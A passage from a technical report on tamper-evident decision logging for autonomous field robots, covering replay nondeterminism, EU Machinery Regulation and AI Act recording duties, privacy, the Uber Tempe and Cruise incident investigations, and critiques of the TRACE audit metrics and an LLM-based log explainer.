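Li's software also cannot yet recover from an interrupted write. If a collision cut the power while a record was being written, the damaged last line would fail the check, and the log reader returns no updates unless every line passes. Someone would have to repair the log by hand, which is a problem if it is to serve as evidence. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the tests, because the code was private when Li wrote the preprint, and the version described lacked the experiment scripts and raw results.

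### Why rerunning the software can give a different decision

One kind of *replay* reapplies stored updates, as Li's software does. This reconstructs what the robot believed without running its detector again, so if the detector mistook a person for a post, the replay shows a post every time. To find out why, a reviewer needs a second kind of replay, which feeds the original images and scans back into the perception and planning software. This may produce a different decision even if nobody has altered anything.

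One cause is timing. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, give the example of a planner that calculates a command every 20 ms from the latest objects a detector has found. If the detector takes slightly longer in one run, the planner uses image 2 instead of image 3. On the weeding robot, consecutive images might show a person at 9.05 m and then 8.90 m. With a range error of up to 1 m, the older image would give the verdict "satisfied" and the gate would let the robot drive on, while the newer image would give "undecided" and the gate would make the robot look again.

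Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured such variation in a synthetic model of driving software. They ran it 20 times for 60 seconds each. For 12 of the 15 pairs of planner inputs they examined, how often one input came first changed by more than ten percentage points between runs. The average delay from lidar to control signal ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 ms, mainly because two timers started at different moments in each run. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 13 cm in the extra time.

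The same problem occurs with real sensor data. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) played one recorded lidar drive through ROS 2 software that estimates a vehicle's position, 100 times on each of several processors. The results were identical every time on one processor but varied considerably on others. On a small ARM chip, the estimate went completely wrong because the processor couldn't keep up with the data. A reviewer who reran an incident on a slow laptop could therefore blame the robot for an error the laptop caused.

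All three teams remove this variation by fixing the order in which the software's steps run. Sagmeister and colleagues then got identical results on every processor they tested. However, a repeatable rerun uses an order and delays chosen by the tool, which may differ from those in the field. To reproduce the field decision, the robot also has to log which image and scan each step used, the order in which the steps ran, and any random numbers the software drew.

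The robot could instead run its software in a fixed order while it works. With the tool by Teper and colleagues, the order never changed, and the average delay stayed at about 101 ms. That delay would take about a third of the weeding robot's 290 ms limit for sending a stop command. The tool also doesn't yet convert ROS 2 actions such as "weed row 14".

Parallel calculation is another source of differences. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it calculates at the same time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on one device usually agree, but different processor models may split the sums differently.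 *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that some parallel operations can also vary between runs, and that deep-learning software can be extremely sensitive to this.

These differences are usually too small to change a decision. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi and changed only the software component that did the arithmetic. The numerical outputs changed for all 1,000 images, but the predicted label changed for none. A robot's detector, however, may use a threshold such as 0.3, in which case it could keep a box that scores 0.300001 but discard one that scores 0.299999. When the network in the study used 8-bit whole numbers, the outputs were identical on all four boards tested.

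Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found that the software sometimes ran a different component from the one they had requested, without an error message. A decision record should therefore identify the component that ran, not just the one in the configuration file.

By the time of a review, an update may have replaced the detector's weights, a driver or a numerical library. The digests in the record would reveal the change, but a rerun needs the old files, so the manufacturer has to archive every version it installs. If the robot consulted a language model over the internet, the provider may have withdrawn the version the robot used.

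A rerun that produces a different decision from the recorded one is weak evidence of tampering. The evidence is stronger if the reviewer runs the archived software on the same type of computer, supplies the recorded inputs in their recorded order, and still gets "drive on" a hundred times where the record contains "stop". Even then, the robot may have stopped because of an input it failed to log, such as a worker pressing the emergency stop.

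## What laws and standards require to be recorded

Two European Union laws will soon set a minimum for what a robot must record. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. As of October 2026, neither yet requires a manufacturer to store anything about a field robot's decisions. Both are vague about what a log must contain.

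### Two logs under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most powered machines with moving parts. These include "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. The regulation applies to the weeding robot, an inspection rover and, normally, a haul truck built for a mine rather than for public roads. Tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor rules are exempt, but machinery mounted on them is not. A weeder mounted on a driverless tractor could therefore have to keep a log even though the tractor does not.

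Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains two recording duties. One applies to the control systems of all machinery in scope. The machine must log the versions of safety software uploaded after it was sold or first used, along with "the data generated in relation to an intervention". The log must cover five years from each upload.

The regulation doesn't define "intervention". Section 1.1.9 uses the word for access to a machine's hardware or software, and requires the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. If the word means the same in section 1.2.1, the log has to show that a technician changed the weeding robot's 8 m limit, but not that the operator took over by remote control on the wet slope.

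The other duty is to record data on the safety-related decision-making of software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year after collection. It applies only to machinery "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that is designed for varying levels of autonomy.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A robot that keeps learning in the field clearly qualifies. Whether the weeding robot's detector qualifies is less clear, because the manufacturer trained it before the sale and its weights change only when someone installs an update. The annex's general principles mention hazards from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests that a fixed network doesn't count. If so, the manufacturer has no duty under this provision to record the detector's decisions. A cautious manufacturer would record them anyway, because an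 authority might read the term more broadly.

Both duties exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation therefore gives an injured person or an insurer no right to see the data. "Exclusively" may also forbid the farm to use the data for its own accident review, or it may only limit the purpose for which the manufacturer must provide the data.

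The duties in section 1.2.1 are requirements for the machine's design. The regulation provides for penalties against "economic operators", meaning manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A farm that only uses the robot is none of these. Section 1.2.1 does not require the farm to keep the data, though wiping the drive after a near miss might break other laws.

The difference between the two retention periods can also leave a gap in the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer updates the weeding robot on 3 May 2027 and the robot comes too close to someone the next day. The entry about the update must be kept until May 2032, but the decision data may be deleted in May 2028. If the person sues in 2029, the log may still show which software the robot was running but not what it detected.

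Keeping a year of decision records is affordable. In 1,000 working hours, the weeding robot would write 72 to 180 GB of them, compared with about 2,700 TB of raw images. The regulation doesn't specify whether "data on the safety related decision-making process" includes images, so the records it requires could fit on a single drive or take up thousands of terabytes.

Machines that a manufacturer placed on the market before 20 January 2027 under the old rules may still be sold afterwards. A robot that a dealer received in December 2026 could reach a farm the following spring without either log.

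Some requirements concern live information rather than stored records. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active. This requirement could affect a robot that works for six hours without a connection more than any logging duty would. But the regulation also describes the supervision as "non permanent", so it is unclear whether the robot must stop when it loses radio contact.

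### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems. Article 12, as Solozobov quotes it, requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, which would be the farm.

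Article 12 lists specific log contents only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The weeding robot detects people but doesn't identify them, so this list doesn't apply to it. Solozobov calls the logs that the Act requires "tamper-resistant", but the quoted passages from Articles 12 and 19 contain no such requirement.

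A field robot's AI can be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including safety components in gas supply and evaluating workers. A pipeline rover whose AI helps keep a gas supply safe might qualify. Software that rates farm workers from a weeding robot's footage might also qualify, even though weeding itself is not a listed use.

AI can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product. As adopted in 2024, the article applies only if the product law requires an independent body to assess the product. The machinery law places self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions in its strictest category. Whether a machine's AI is high-risk can therefore also depend on the undefined term "self-evolving".

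The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The weeding robot's person detector meets this test. Its weed detector probably doesn't, because the recitals exclude functions that serve only automation or better performance. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a path planner could qualify even if its developer designed it only to save fuel.

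Under the same amendment, only a few of the AI Act's provisions still apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 aren't among them. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to the instruction, reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the additions must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 12, as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and apply by 2 August 2028.

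That list omits Article 26, so the farm's six-month minimum may not carry over, though the manufacturer's should in some form. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the change as reorganising duties rather than removing them, but adds that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk rules from their general start date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems have until December 2027, and AI in products that the Act still covers directly has until August 2028. The resulting duties are:

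| Duty | Who or what it covers | What to record | How long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, software log | All machinery in scope | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Self-evolving machinery with varying levels of autonomy | Data on safety-related decision-making | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
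| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI, except AI regulated through machinery law | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of the same systems | The logs those systems generate | At least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| Additions to the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machinery | Not yet written | Not yet written | By 2 August 2028 |

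If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's deadline, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The pipeline rover's manufacturer would therefore have a reason to keep an old design unchanged.

### Farms, mines and roads

The most specific recording duty applies to road vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a system that records certain events, including switching the automation on or off, requests for the driver to take over, the start of an emergency manoeuvre and detected collisions. The main purpose is to establish whether the person or the system was driving. A similar log on the weeding robot would contain its emergency stop and the operator's takeover, but not "person, 12 m" or the 8 m rule.

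The documents for off-road sectors have less legal force. ISO 18497 covers the safety of automated agricultural machinery, and ISO 17757 covers the safety of autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining gives guidance on meeting legal duties but is not itself a regulation. Any recording these three documents call for is therefore at most advisory, though a mine operator can make it mandatory in the contract for its haul trucks.

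Standards may determine what the European logs contain. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised for the purpose, can presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions expects a separate request for standards on machinery with AI. If one of those standards listed the fields to record for safety decisions, most manufacturers would probably adopt the list, because otherwise they would have to prove conformity another way.

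### Transparency levels and what regulators asked for

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In the draft that Winfield, Booth and colleagues presented in 2021, level 1 for users is a manual that explains how the system behaves in typical situations. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 calls for continuous explanations adapted to the user.

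The weeding robot could reach level 3 for its operator by displaying the reason field of its latest record, even if it kept that record for less than a day. Answering a question in the field and storing evidence for an investigator are separate tasks, so a farm that wants both has to ask for a level for operators and a level for investigators when it buys the robot. Solozobov points out that the standard sets its levels for the process as a whole and doesn't define the data for a single event. Two robots at the same level could therefore keep records that no common tool can read.

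At a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, British regulators discussed similar questions about inspection robots. Six regulatory and assurance bodies took part, responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers anonymously, so readers can't tell which body asked for what.

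The participants wanted documents that explain the robot's decision-making to those affected, evidence that operators can step in, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They also wanted people to be able to challenge harmful decisions. One group discussed a Clearpath Husky that looks for landslips along a railway, where trespassers may appear without warning. The group wanted its decisions to be "legally defensible".

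Abeywickrama and colleagues don't list event logs among the evidence. Most of what the participants requested, such as hazard analyses, simulations and trials, would exist before the robot starts work. A document explaining how the weeding robot generally decides to stop wouldn't show why it failed to stop on a particular morning. Without a record of that decision, it would be hard for the injured person to challenge it or for the farm to defend it.

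### Which fields the weeding robot must fill in

The table compares the fields in the weeding robot's record with the two duties in the Machinery Regulation. The last column applies only if the robot counts as self-evolving. "Probably" marks a field that the regulation doesn't name but that seems to belong to a safety-related decision.

| Field | Five-year software log | One-year decision data |
|---|---|---|
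| Record number and time | Date of each upload | Date, to calculate the year |
| Key action | No | Probably, if it affects safety |
| Evidence links | No | Unclear |
| Provenance | Safety-software versions only | Unclear |
| Estimate | No | Probably |
| Sensor condition | No | Unclear |
| Rule check and verdict | No | Probably |
| Action chosen | No | Probably |
| Reason and alternatives | No | Unclear |
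| Gate response | No | Probably |
| Execution trace | Interventions in the software only | Unclear, as the outcome follows the decision |
| Digest of the previous record | No | No |

If the robot doesn't count as self-evolving, its record for an entire season could be a single line, such as "3 May 2027, detector weights 3.2 installed by the manufacturer". The record wouldn't need to include the encounter at 10:14.

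If it does count, the manufacturer might argue that an entry such as "10:14:09.8, person at 8.4 m, undecided, look again" is enough. An authority could see from this entry that the gate followed its rule, but not that dust covered the lens, and it couldn't find the image in which the detector first missed the person.

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation requires adequate protection against corruption for data that are critical to the machine's compliance. These data arguably include a log whose only legal purpose is to demonstrate compliance. The regulation doesn't mention hash chains or anchors. A hash chain would help to meet the requirement, but a write-protected drive might too.

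### Evidence and the privacy of passers-by

An image of a recognisable person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A person on the footpath hasn't agreed to be recorded and may not notice the camera. Data-protection law still applies where the AI Act requires logging, as the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment.

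The Machinery Regulation's requirement for decision data is a weak reason for a farm to keep a year of video, as long as the regulation doesn't mention images and a few kilobytes per decision may be enough. The farm can better justify keeping a short clip of a near miss, because it may need the clip to establish what happened or to answer a legal claim.

The simplest compromise is to keep different data for different periods. The weeding robot could store its decision records for a year and its saved clips for 30 days, and overwrite everything else within seconds. If someone reports an incident, the farm keeps the relevant clip until the matter is settled. The 30-day period is a choice, not a legal limit. A shorter one would better protect the privacy of passers-by, but the evidence may be gone by the time someone reports an injury.

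Records without images can also identify people. If the records show someone at the same bend in the footpath at 7:10 every morning, a neighbour would know who it is. The farm should therefore restrict access to the records too, and log who opens them.

Blurring faces protects people in clips used for training or routine checks, but only if the blurring software detects them. If it misses the same people as the robot's detector, their faces stay visible in the images reviewers most want to see. Blurring also changes the pixels, so a reviewer can't rerun the original decision from a blurred copy. The farm could keep the original encrypted and give the key to someone outside the farm who agrees to release it only after an incident.

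If the weeding robot keeps only the digests of its images in the hash chain of its tamper-evident log, the farm can delete an image and the chain remains valid. This avoids the problem Solozobov mentions for a format that stores the decisions of connected devices on a blockchain, where permanent records clash with the right to have personal data erased.

A digest of an image reveals practically nothing about it, but a digest of a short entry, such as a worker's name, is less safe, because anyone with a staff list can calculate the digest of every name and compare. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before it calculates the digest. If it stores that number with the name and later deletes both, nobody can test names against the digest any more.

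The robot has to see people on the footpath to stop for them, even though pointing the cameras elsewhere would best protect the privacy of passers-by. Its detector can process the whole image while the recorder stores only the part that shows the field. If someone then steps off the path and the robot reacts too late, the archive won't show when that person first came into view. The farm could instead record the path with lidar alone, which usually shows where someone was without showing a face.

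## What review after an incident can and cannot establish

If the weeding robot comes too close to someone, a reviewer has to rely on what the robot stored and what people remember. Winfield and colleagues list the three questions that accident investigators ask in fields such as aviation and healthcare: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In two crashes involving automated cars, many of the answers came from logs.

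### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
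|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Classified it by lidar as "other" and assumed that it was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and between standing still and driving in the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Classified it as a bicycle and assumed that it was standing still |
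| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Classified it as a bicycle fully in the car's path, could no longer steer around it, and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Ended the suppression, sounded a warning and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

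The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the software detected the woman early but didn't brake. The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed, so it kept treating the woman as a new, stationary object as she walked across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

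When the software finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. The car covered about 19 m in that second. If it had braked immediately at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s², with no brake lag, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63.

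Because of a communication delay, investigators couldn't tell from the log whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. The account of the software's rules also changed during the investigation. According to the summary in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber at first told investigators that the car could not make emergency braking manoeuvres under computer control, but the final report describes the more complicated rule with the one-second delay.

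Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better there than the video suggests. In the video, the woman first becomes visible about 2 seconds before the impact, which would have left the operator almost no time to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

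The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. The camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, but the phone was out of view.

A separate check could probably have changed the outcome. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted an automatic emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

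Uber also reran the recorded sensor data on a newer version of its software. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But Uber had changed the software after the crash, so the rerun shows little about how the software would handle an accident its developers had never seen. The Volvo system is better evidence of what a check could have done at the time, because it was already in the car.

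### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless Cruise taxi then hit her too. According to Luu's notes on the later investigation, the taxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software then incorrectly identified where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi itself was. The taxi therefore drove on instead of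 making an emergency stop.

A decision record of this moment could have been complete and still contained all three errors. A gate that relied on the same estimates could also have let the taxi move. A simpler rule that would not have needed those estimates is to keep the vehicle where it is after any contact with a person until someone has looked underneath. On a busy road, this would sometimes leave a taxi blocking traffic. In a field, a stopped robot would cause little disruption, so the weeding robot could follow this rule whenever its contact sensor registers a collision.

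The regulators also had trouble getting the evidence. Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), the company said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but they received only part of it because of internet problems. Cruise later wrote that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the incident. A hash chain would not have helped regulators who didn't know the rest of the video existed. An outside party that had received the clip's length along with its digest could have noticed that part of the video was missing.

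Koopman (2024) describes the published investigation, which consists of a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, much of it about who knew what and who told whom, and an 86-page technical analysis. The technical analysis is redacted, so outsiders can check its findings only in part. Cruise commissioned both documents. It acknowledges in a filing that a judge had ordered it to submit the law firm's report to a California regulator.

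The NTSB was independent of Uber but relied on the company to play back the car's sensor data. It could check some of that data against Volvo's recording modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The two sources matched on how the car had moved, but Volvo's modules could not confirm what Uber's software had detected. On the weeding robot, a motor controller with its own memory could provide a similar partial check.

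### Finding the causes

Winfield and colleagues propose a procedure for investigating accidents with social robots. Investigators gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and, if necessary, make changes. For the analysis they use *why-because analysis*, in which the team draws a graph of the events and tests each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that never sounded.

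In the Tempe crash, several factors plausibly pass this test, and the evidence for them came from different places:

| Factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The software discarded the woman's earlier positions | The car's log and information about the software's design |
| The software suppressed braking for one second | The car's log and information about the software's design |
| Volvo's braking system was off | Information from Volvo and Uber; the system's own module had recorded nothing |
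| The operator was looking down | The camera inside the car |
| The operator was streaming a show | Phone records |
| Uber rarely checked how its operators behaved | An investigation of the company's procedures |

A decision record could have covered only the first two factors, and even for those, the investigators needed to know how the software was designed. The log showed that the object's history was missing after each change of class, but not that the developers had intended this.

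In the fictional case of the care robot that failed to report a fall, investigators found the likely reason for its faulty sensor data only when they interviewed a cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week because the housing complex required it. The robot had also asked aloud for help restoring its lost connection, but nobody had done so. The investigators recommended that the robot send such requests to a maintenance engineer and that the cleaner stop using disinfectant. On a farm, someone who cleans the weeding robot with a pressure washer might have information about a damaged lens that the log lacks.

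People are more likely to volunteer such information if it can't be used against them. A worker who switched off the gate because it kept stopping the robot has little reason to admit it to a manager who might fire them. Winfield and colleagues point out that aviation separates safety investigations from decisions about blame and liability. Investigators also have to avoid blaming the last person involved for a failure that person only partly controlled. In Tempe, the operator wasn't watching the road, but Uber had also removed the second operator who used to ride in its test cars.

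A record of autonomous decisions might miss most accidents. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while people were dealing with faults. The weeding robot's logger should therefore keep running while someone clears a jammed tool, even though the robot isn't making decisions then.

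### What TRACE measures

Temel designed TRACE to give investigators a complete chain from sensor data to action. It has four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Semantic perception | Lists the detected objects and the sensor data behind them |
| Belief reasoning | Estimates what the robot can't observe directly, such as a pedestrian's intentions |
| Action synthesis | Selects an action and stores the alternatives, the reason and the conditions that would have changed the choice |
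| Execution verification | Compares the intended behaviour with the actual behaviour and writes the record |

Temel defines three main measures of how well someone could audit the result. *Evidence traceability* is the share of the factors in a decision *d* that have a documented link to sensor data:

ET(*d*) = (factors with a documented link) / (all factors in *d*).

Suppose the weeding robot bases a stop on an object's class, its distance, the state of the tools and the robot's own position. If the position has no complete link, ET is 3/4, or 75%. A second version gives credit for incomplete chains:

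ET<sub>partial</sub>(*d*) = (1/*n*) Σ (documented levels of factor *f* / maximum levels),

where *n* is the number of factors. If the log documents two of three levels for the position and all levels for the others, the result is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3)/4, or about 92%.

*Temporal continuity* is the share of a period from *t*₁ to *t*₂ that the log covers:

TC = 1 − Σ gap<sub>*i*</sub> / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

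*Decision reconstructability*, DR(*d*), is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, and 0 if any of them is missing.

All three measures can give high scores to a log that doesn't explain the accident. Temel calculates them only from what the software logged, so unlogged factors can't lower the scores. In Tempe, a log that linked every class to its lidar data could have reached an ET of 100% without recording the discarded positions. If the weeding robot's log has a gap of 0.6 seconds in an hour, its TC is 99.98%, even if the collision happened in that gap. DR is still 1 if the robot stopped because someone pressed the emergency stop but the log lists "person detected" as the reason.

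For the evaluation, Temel simulated a warehouse robot in five situations: a clear path, a pedestrian crossing at medium distance, a pedestrian closer than 2 m, several pedestrians, and a forklift on a collision course. Each situation ran for 100 decision cycles, and at ten decisions a second, the 500 cycles amount to only 50 seconds of driving.

Temel also chose how often the logging would fail. The simulation corrupted 3% of evidence links, lost 2% of the links between causes and effects, cut off 2% of the reasons and failed to produce 2.5% of the counterfactuals in time. The last two rates largely determine the result for reconstructability. If these failures occur independently, the expected number of affected records is

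500 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.975) ≈ 22.

Temel reports 23, so the test mostly returned the failure rates that Temel had put into it.

The formula for DR does not require counterfactuals, which may explain the mismatch between those 23 failures and the published 98.1%. If only the missing reasons counted as failures, the expected result would be 98%. But the results for single situations include 96.6%, 98.2% and 98.8%, which can't be the share of successes in 100 yes-or-no tests.

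The figures for temporal continuity are also inconsistent. Temel reports that 5 of 500 records were missing, which gives 99.0%. The results by situation are 100% for four situations and 99% for the fifth, which implies one missing record and an overall figure of 99.8%.

The comparison with other methods is weaker still, because Temel estimated their scores from what they are designed to do:

| Method | Evidence traceability | Temporal continuity | Reconstructability |
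|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, simulated | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| SHAP, estimated | 30–35% | 0% | Not applicable |
| LIME, estimated | 25–30% | 0% | Not applicable |
| Attention, estimated | 20–25% | 70–80% | Not applicable |

TRACE added only 0.12 milliseconds per decision in the simulation, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Temel's proposed retention limits are a bigger problem for later review. The system would keep full detail for all decisions for only 24 hours, then keep complete records of flagged decisions and only summaries of the rest, so it may lose the details of an unflagged near miss. Temel acknowledges that the measures don't show whether investigators find the records useful, and plans to test this with them.

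### Explaining a prediction afterwards

LIME and SHAP, two of the methods in Temel's comparison, explain a model's individual predictions. LIME varies an input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs.

Suppose the weeding robot's software gives a "person" score of 0.1 without data from either sensor, 0.4 with the camera alone, 0.3 with the lidar alone and 0.9 with both. The camera adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the lidar. Its contribution is the average:

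φ<sub>camera</sub> = ½ [(0.4 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.45.

The same calculation gives 0.35 for the lidar. The camera and lidar together account for the full increase of 0.8, and a reviewer can see that the camera mattered more for this score.

The calculation doesn't show what the robot did with the score. In Tempe, a reviewer could have used LIME or SHAP to examine why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. But even explaining every prediction this way wouldn't have revealed that the software discarded her earlier positions between those moments. That fault was outside the classifier, in how the software connected the predictions.

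Attention weights show how strongly a network weighs different parts of its input, but Jain and Wallace, whom Temel cites, found that these weights often don't reflect what caused the output.

LIME and SHAP are still useful for finding out why a detector made a mistake. A reviewer can apply them months later if the robot saved the image and the manufacturer kept the network. Suppose hiding a worker's high-visibility vest in the image reduces the "person" score from 0.8 to 0.2. The detector may be relying on the vest, and the manufacturer can test this on other images. If the detector does rely on the vest, every robot that uses it could miss people in ordinary clothes. The reviewer can't discover this from a decision record that contains only the final score and a digest of the image.

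### A language model that explains the log

Most farm workers could not read a raw ROS 2 log. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta et al., 2024) combines a tamper-evident recorder with a language model that answers questions about the recording. The recorder stores 15 kinds of ROS 2 data, including camera images, lidar scans, planned paths and speed commands. It calculates chained digests of selected messages and sends them to an Ethereum blockchain, while the messages stay in an ordinary recording file. Anyone can check whether a digest is on the blockchain.

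The researchers tested the system with a simulated robot in a virtual hospital. In the first scenario, the robot drove to three goals without meeting an obstacle. In the second, an obstacle forced it to find another route to the second goal. In the third, an additional obstacle blocked the only door to the first goal, so the robot had to give up on that goal. They compared an unprotected recording with five ways of selecting messages, and ran each set-up six times per scenario, for 108 runs in total.

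Calculating more digests caused the recorder to lose more messages:

| Messages with a digest | Messages lost, compared with an unprotected recording |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 5%, even for data sent more than 300 times a second |
| 1 in 50, or a different rate for each kind of data | Less than 10% |
| 1 in 10 | Up to more than 30% for data sent about 100 times a second or more |

Processor use stayed around 30% on a six-core server, and memory use differed by no more than 0.5 GB between set-ups. The blockchain was simulated, so the test didn't measure the fees or delays of the real Ethereum network.

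Fernández-Becerra and colleagues recommend one digest per 100 messages as the most efficient option and conclude that the system guarantees unalterable data. But each digest covers only the selected message and the previous digest, so someone could edit the 99 messages in between without breaking the chain. The simulated camera sent about 26 images a second, so only one image every 3.9 seconds would have a digest. The weeding robot travels 5.9 m in that time, and the only image of a person could easily be unprotected. A digest computed over each complete block of 100 messages would cover all of them.

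Before the language model answers a question, another program filters the recording and adds its own conclusions. For example, it can infer that an obstacle made the robot change its route if consecutive points on the planned path are unusually far apart and the lidar data fit that explanation. A search function then selects the relevant passages, and Llama 2, a fairly small open language model, writes the answer.

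The researchers asked each of 16 questions six times per scenario, which produced 288 answers. They used GPT-4, a stronger model, to compare these with correct answers that people had prepared. GPT-4 rated at least 75% of the answers correct in every scenario. At 75%, a reviewer who asked all 16 questions would get four wrong answers on average.

The model did worse on some of the questions that matter most after an incident. In the third scenario, it sometimes failed to recognise that the robot had cancelled or aborted a goal. In the first scenario, it correctly answered only slightly more than half of the questions about particular goals and positions. Other questions were easier, such as which component of the navigation software finds a path. A language model could answer that from general knowledge without using the log.

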